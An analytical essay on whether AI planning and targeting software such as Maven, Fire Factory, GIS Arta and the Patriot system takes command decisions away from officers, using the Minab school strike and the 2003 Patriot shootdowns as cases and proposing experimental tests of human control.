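On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school had once shared a compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force. By about 2017, walls and a separate entrance had divided the school from the base, but US databases still listed the whole site as military.

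The first accounts blamed people for the error. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. He argued that AI would have been less likely to make the mistake, since software that compares old and new satellite images could have detected the walls. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but he also cites a preliminary military assessment that the site entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

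Later reports give the software a larger role, but they conflict. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that the platform used to develop targets contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". In September, Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Torpey's summary, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), the officials listed overreliance on Maven among the causes, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it was unclear why.

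These two accounts point to different failures. If a warning appeared and officers dismissed it, they made the choice themselves, however badly. If no warning appeared and they took that to mean the record was sound, they never noticed there was a choice to make. This second failure would support premise 4, and it is the kind of omission that the experiments with cadets could not measure. Both accounts could be true, since a general notice that some records are old differs from an alert about one site, and the platform in CNN's report may not have been Maven.

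Maven's clearest contribution was to the order of attack. People entered the Minab site among other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Torpey reports that work on the target list took minutes instead of hours, and that this pace left less time for further confirmation. If the site had been scheduled for the third week, someone might have checked it again. So the ranking may have helped determine how much checking the school received, which would be a serious decision to leave to software. But it isn't known whether an officer reviewed the ranking, or whether a human planner would also have put a supposed Revolutionary Guards base on the first day's list.

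Other failures had nothing to do with Maven. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any such team reviewed the site. Palantir denies its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. It has since added a feature that rechecks intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target.

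On the present evidence, people made most of the decisions that led to the strike. They left the old record in place, demanded the pace, cut the reviewers and approved the target. A United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States responsible and found reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The case is stronger evidence of people failing to revise a plan than of a machine taking over a decision.

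Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. He is right that a force which never checks will repeat its errors. But checking afterwards only helps later decisions, and command over a strike depends on what people can change before it happens.

### Israeli raids and Ukrainian guns

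Fire Factory handles more of the allocation than Maven is known to. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the Israeli military used it to calculate munition loads, set priorities among thousands of approved targets, assign them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. A separate system recommended targets. An Israeli official told Bloomberg that human operators vetted individual targets and raid plans. A colonel said that work that had once taken hours now took minutes, plus a few more for human review.

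If a plan pairs 1,000 targets with aircraft and an officer has five minutes to review it, the officer has 0.3 seconds per pairing. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the officer can check the overall shape of the raid and other people have already approved the targets. But the officer doesn't have time to question each pairing, such as why a particular crew got the most heavily defended site. The program would in practice determine how the danger is divided among the crews, unless it reported that division separately or squadron commanders were free to swap missions. Bloomberg did not report the size of a typical plan, so the calculation shows only how much a few minutes of review can cover.

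The Ukrainian artillery software GIS Arta takes target positions reported by drones and observers and finds a gun that is free and in range. The Times of London reported in May 2022 that the software had cut the time from spotting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to one. With it, Ukrainian gunners could spread their guns out, which makes them harder to destroy, and still concentrate fire on one place.

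Most of these matches are no more command decisions than a choice between two identical drones, and an army that fires 19 minutes sooner loses fewer people. The choice of gun matters when shells are scarce or firing reveals a gun's position, because the software then helps decide which crew risks return fire. A brigade commander could settle this in advance by limiting how often each gun fires. It is unclear how often Ukrainian commanders have set such limits through the software.

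### Patriot in 2003

The oldest of the four cases is also the clearest example of software determining a decision. Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq could identify, track and engage incoming missiles largely by themselves. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and damaged it.

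On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found the software's criteria too broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and the battery was operating alone because its communications equipment had not arrived.

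A person fired that missile, so formally a human decided. But the crew relied almost entirely on a label, and the label depended on criteria that people far from Kuwait had set without this war in mind. A mosaic cell cut off by jamming would be in a similar position.

In the second shootdown, on April 2, nobody chose to fire. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realizing that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself. Its interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. That one engagement meets the working definition, although people had chosen the mode and could have switched it off.

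The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot air defense system fired automatically because designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting for a person could be fatal. The 2003 Iraq war brought nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Choosing how broadly to define a missile therefore means deciding how much danger to friendly pilots to accept in order to protect troops on the ground. Army doctrine gives such decisions to commanders, but the software's settings had largely fixed this trade-off in advance. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training.

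Outsiders can follow the Tornado case this closely because Britain published its inquiry's findings about a year later. The Pentagon has been slower with Minab. An independent investigation reached Central Command in April 2026, according to KEYT, a California news station, and an official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November. It has not publicly answered a letter from more than 120 House Democrats asking what part Maven played. It also hasn't published how Maven compares strike options, how long reviewers spend on a target, or how often commanders choose something other than the first recommendation.

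## What evidence could settle the question

The dispute over whether software commands a mosaic force is partly about fact and partly about definition. Evidence can show who or what determines a plan, including which crew takes the greatest risk, but it cannot test Pigeau and McCann's view that command requires a human will.

Five tests bear on the factual question. Each has to examine a specific decision, because a commander may firmly control when a force attacks while software determines who escorts a tanker.

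| Test | Result that suggests software commands | Result that suggests people command |
|---|---|---|
| Change the commander's stated intent | The assignments stay the same, or change in ways the commander did not ask for | The assignments change as the commander asked |
| Swap commanders and software versions | A new software version changes the plan much more than a new commander does | A new commander changes the plan more |
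| Count the workable, different plans the commander sees | Other workable plans exist, but all those on the screen settle the choice the same way | The plans on the screen settle it in different ways |
| Plant bad plans | Commanders approve them | Commanders reject them and still approve good ones |
| Replay decisions without the human's input | The result stays the same | The result changes |

Changing the intent mainly tests premise 3, that orders leave the choices open. Counting plans and planting bad ones test premise 4, that approval does not return the choices to the commander. Swaps and replays can test either, depending on what the tester changes.

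### Changing the commander's intent

A tester can run the software twice with the same forces, map and intelligence, changing only what the commander wants. In the interceptor example, one order might only rank the three sites, and the other might add that the town must have cover. If the town gets an interceptor only under the second order, the commander controls that choice. The intelligence has to stay the same because, as Richard and colleagues point out, a plan that changes because software has misread the commander's intent can look like one that adapts to new information. The tester should also reword an order without changing its meaning. If the rewording moves as many units as a real change of intent does, the commander does not control the plan.

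Future planning tools may let testers vary many kinds of instruction. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) sketches a US Army planning tool whose users could state objectives, add constraints, correct a draft and give one goal more weight than another. One example constraint is to stay 800 to 1,000 meters above mountain terrain, and a plan that broke it would be easy to spot. It would be harder to tell whether the software had responded enough to a request to give crew safety more weight.

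Researchers have run this kind of test on language models in medical triage, which involves choosing which patient to treat first. In *ALIGN* (2025), changing the value researchers told a model to follow changed its choice of patient. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) also measured what models chose when given no value. Testing a planning tool the same way, with no priorities set, would show which options it tends to select when an order leaves a choice open.

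Results from bargaining are more mixed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that changing the level of patience in an agent's instructions significantly changed the payoffs in simulations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Sellers who stated higher asking prices got more for their goods, but once Anthropic accounted for those prices, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. If planning tools behave similarly, a specific instruction such as "keep 20 missiles in reserve" will shape a plan more reliably than a general one such as "be bold".

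The agents did follow some instructions about style. One employee wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, and it played that character while it haggled. Planning software could likewise repeat a commander's phrases in its explanation without changing how it assigns units. Testers should therefore compare the assignments and ignore the wording.

A failed test could reflect an unclear order rather than a flaw in the software. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people wrote prompts for an AI agent that would choose among lotteries for them. Agents that learned from a person's past choices did better than agents that had only the prompt, apparently because people struggled to put their preferences into words. A tester could check for this problem by giving the same order to a human staff. If the staff also misunderstands it, the order is probably unclear.

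### Swapping commanders and software

Changing an order can show that a commander is able to influence the plan, but not how much influence the commander has compared with the software. To compare them, a tester could have two commanders each plan the same mission with each of two software versions, and record the share of the force assigned to a risky task. The numbers in this table are invented.

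| | Cautious commander | Bold commander |
|---|---|---|
| Software X | 30% | 40% |
| Software Y | 60% | 70% |

The overall average is 50 percent. The software versions average 35 and 65, so each is 15 points from the overall average. The commanders average 45 and 55, so each is 5 points from it. Variance uses the squares of these distances, 15² = 225 for the software and 5² = 25 for the commanders. The software therefore accounts for

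225 ÷ (225 + 25) = 90 percent

of the variance. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, so testers should report the plain differences too. Changing the software moves the result by 30 points, and changing the commander moves it by 10.

Swapping one commander for another may change little because the two agree, even if either could have rewritten the plan. Officers who attended the same schools may want much the same thing. Both may also be in the habit of accepting whatever a competent staff proposes, whether the staff is human or not. A small change is therefore weaker evidence that the software sets the risk than a critic of mosaic warfare would think.

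The remedy is to repeat the test with the same commanders and two human staffs in place of the software.

| Staff A (cautious, bold) | Staff B (cautious, bold) | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40% | 60%, 70% | The software has no more influence than a human staff |
| 45%, 55% | 47%, 57% | The commanders differ little, but the software moves the plan much more than a staff does |
| 30%, 70% | 32%, 72% | The commanders differ a lot, and the software suppresses most of the difference |

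If human staffs produced the same numbers as the software, a critic would have to say that the staffs also had some de facto command. The working definition allows this, but it would be odd to blame mosaic warfare for it.

A large software effect doesn't always mean that the software made the commander's choice for her. Software Y may have found a way to use decoys that makes the task so much safer that a cautious commander who understood both plans would prefer to send 60 percent. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) addresses a similar problem by comparing two AI systems that advised workers. Their results differed mainly because of what each system got right, rather than how the workers responded to it. A tester could show the cautious commander both plans side by side. If she then picks 30 percent, software Y had made a choice that she would have made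 differently.

Each combination also needs many runs, because random variation can hide the effect a tester is looking for. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical planning system that gives two staffs different plans from identical inputs, although neither staff has made a mistake. In one comparison in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applied wargame adjudication methods to AI judges, the choice of method accounted for 4.2 percent of the variance, and 65.3 percent remained unexplained. The averages also concealed disagreements about individual cases. Similarly, two software versions might each send half the force on the risky task but pick different crews, and a test that recorded only the share would find no difference.

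Anthropic tested the effect of swapping models in a market where AI agents traded on people's behalf. It ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly gave each person's agent either a strong model or a weaker one. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Changing the model mattered more than telling it to bargain hard. But this was a small pilot with volunteers from one company, and nobody reviewed the deals before the agents closed them. The pilot shows how much software can affect a result when people do not review it, but a headquarters would want to know more than that.

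The participants barely noticed the difference, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets preferred the weaker model's results. Commanders' answers about whether they feel in command would therefore be poor evidence on their own. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines questionnaires with measurements of what drivers do, and a military test could do the same.

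### Counting the plans a commander sees

If software influences a plan more than the commander does, the commander may never have seen an alternative. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish research tool that generates thousands of possible actions for a battalion, more than any commander could read, and evaluates them to find better ones. A tester needs a record of all the plans such a tool generated and which ones it displayed, and independent planners to judge which of the plans it didn't display would have worked.

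The tester then has to check whether the plans on the screen differ on the choice in question. In the interceptor example, four plans follow the commander's ranking. A screen with (4, 0, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0) shows three of the four, but all three leave the town without cover. A screen with only (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1) would give the commander more choice about the town. If only one workable plan exists, a short list does not mean that the software has taken away a choice.

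When a commander picks one of several plans generated by software, the software is still doing the proposing. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports separately who proposed and who selected the options in AI-assisted projects. People made the final choice in 85.5 percent of decisions about methods or parameters, but in nearly two-thirds of those cases they chose something AI had proposed. AI made only 16.9 percent of the proposals about goals or scope. These were not military projects, but a headquarters could likewise report truthfully that humans make almost every final decision while software proposes most of what they choose.

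### Planting bad plans

A commander with good alternatives on the screen may still not examine them. Approval rates are a poor guide to whether commanders examine plans, because Richard and colleagues expect the rates to rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. A tester can distinguish the two by including bad plans in an exercise and seeing whether the commander approves them.

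The exercise must also include good plans. Suppose it has 20 bad plans and 180 good ones. A commander who rejects 16 of the bad plans and 18 of the good ones can tell them apart fairly well. A commander who rejects 16 bad plans and 144 good ones catches as many errors, but has rejected 80 percent of each kind, which is possible without reading the plans.

Bad plans should ideally be rarer than one every ten minutes, because a commander who meets them that often will probably be more alert than one who has approved good plans for a month. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

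The type of flaw in the plan also matters. A commander who rejects an infrared weapon because of cloud is checking the software's technical work. A better test of command is a plan that would work but sacrifices something the commander wants to protect. For this test, the commander must write down some priorities beforehand. One of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios suggests how to build such a plan. In it, software makes two changes that would both appear on a list as unit reassignments. It moves a maintenance unit, which does little harm, and it moves the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the attacking force exposed.

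In another scenario, separate programs write a sound supply plan and a sound strike plan that assume different positions for the same forces. A reviewer who checked each plan separately would approve both. The West Point experiment also included wrong advice, but only about single aircraft.

### Replaying decisions without the human

A replay reruns a recorded decision without the commander's contribution. If the tester replaces the commander's choice of plan with the software's highest-scoring one and the outcome is the same every time, the commander's approval has changed nothing. The tester can also replace the commander's order with a standard one. If this changes the plan a lot, the commander still commands through the order, even if the approval is a formality.

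Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have put a number on the human share of a joint decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define it as

H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action taken, and Y is everything the automation observed, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once someone knows Y. It is 0 if the automation completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

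Suppose software recommends attacking in half of all cases and waiting in the other half, and a commander follows each type of recommendation 90 percent of the time. The human share is 0.47. If the commander follows each type 99 percent of the time, the share falls to 0.08. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) applies this ratio to records of past decisions, provided that learning or fatigue has not changed how people behave over the period. It adds separate measures for single events, including how reasonable the person's action was given the information available.

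The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of command. A commander who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 1. A commander who approved a plan that perfectly followed their own order would score 0, because the software's output would already predict the action. The ratio measures only the commander's influence after the software has run, so testers would also have to vary the order to measure influence before that point.

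Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured the human share in an experiment much like a swap test. Sixty students sorted rectangles into long and short ones, as if inspecting factory products, with advice from a more accurate and a less accurate program. The researchers made the task harder for half the students by making the two groups overlap more in length.

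| Human share of the decision | Less accurate program | More accurate program |
|---|---|---|
| Harder rectangles | 77% | 46% |
| Easier rectangles | 85% | 60% |

Changing the program moved the human share by 25 to 31 points, while changing the person's ability to judge the rectangles moved it by 8 to 14. If planning software keeps improving faster than officers do, the commander's share of decisions should shrink even if nobody changes the rules.

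That would not necessarily be bad. With harder rectangles and the more accurate program, students who made the best use of the advice would have had a share of only 12 percent. Their actual share was 46 percent, and they would have done better by simply following the program. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

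The result of a replay also depends on what replaces the human. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures an action's contribution to a bad outcome by comparing it with a specified alternative. A commander may seem to add nothing compared with automatic approval of the top plan, but a great deal compared with an officer who refuses every plan.

A defender of mosaic warfare could object that a commander who approves a hundred good plans still had the power to refuse them all. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) supports this view by defining people as responsible for an outcome if they could have acted in a way that guaranteed its prevention. A commander who can veto the 2, 2, 0 plan is therefore responsible for it, even with a human share of 0. But the commander can do nothing that would guarantee the town's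 survival. Like the test of effective control in criminal law, this definition can be used to decide who should answer for a plan, but not to determine who chose it.

The opposite kind of replay removes the software. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the steps that programmers would have taken without AI and calculates the fraction that AI saved them. A task that would take 20 steps by hand but takes 11 with the tool scores 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. Programmers with a one-hour limit averaged 0.451 and those with four hours averaged 0.308, but the fraction of AI-written code they kept did not differ significantly. A headquarters' approval rate could likewise stay the same in a crisis while its officers did much less of the thinking. However, the score counts every step equally, so it would not show whether the officers still did the important ones themselves.

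### Where the data could come from

Planning software could record much of this evidence automatically. A useful log would contain the order, every plan the software generated, the plans it displayed, the commander's choice and edits, and the time spent on them. Richard and colleagues want operators' rejections recorded along with the reasons. They also warn that software with a lasting memory can behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has installed a new version. Replaying a decision would therefore require a copy of the memory from that day.

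Logs from real operations could support counts and replays, but they could not isolate the effect of swapping one plan for another, because no two battles present the same problem and nobody should deliberately introduce a bad plan into a real one. Wargames can repeat a problem exactly. Clark and colleagues used a scripted enemy and a model with no random element, so rerunning one of their games with a different plan would show the effect of the plan alone. However, their software was a mock-up, and a new test would need a working tool.

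A swap test looks feasible in the setting of the DASH experiments, which had working tools and serving personnel. Twelve commanders, each planning once with each of two software versions and two human staffs, would need 48 sessions. The 24 sessions with human staffs would take less than eight hours in total at 19 minutes each, roughly what people took in DASH-3. The organizers would need four comparable problems in a varied order, because commanders would remember a problem they had already solved.

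Military researchers have so far published only parts of these tests. For example, players in the mosaic wargames informally changed inputs, and DASH included checks on whether plans would work. Neither set of published results includes a swap or a replay, although armed forces may have run such tests privately.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, will create new opportunities to run such experiments. Its AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. According to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Their own review of 240 testing practices did not assess how well people can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments with human subjects. The Pentagon could test the software thoroughly and still not learn how much of each plan its commanders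 had determined.
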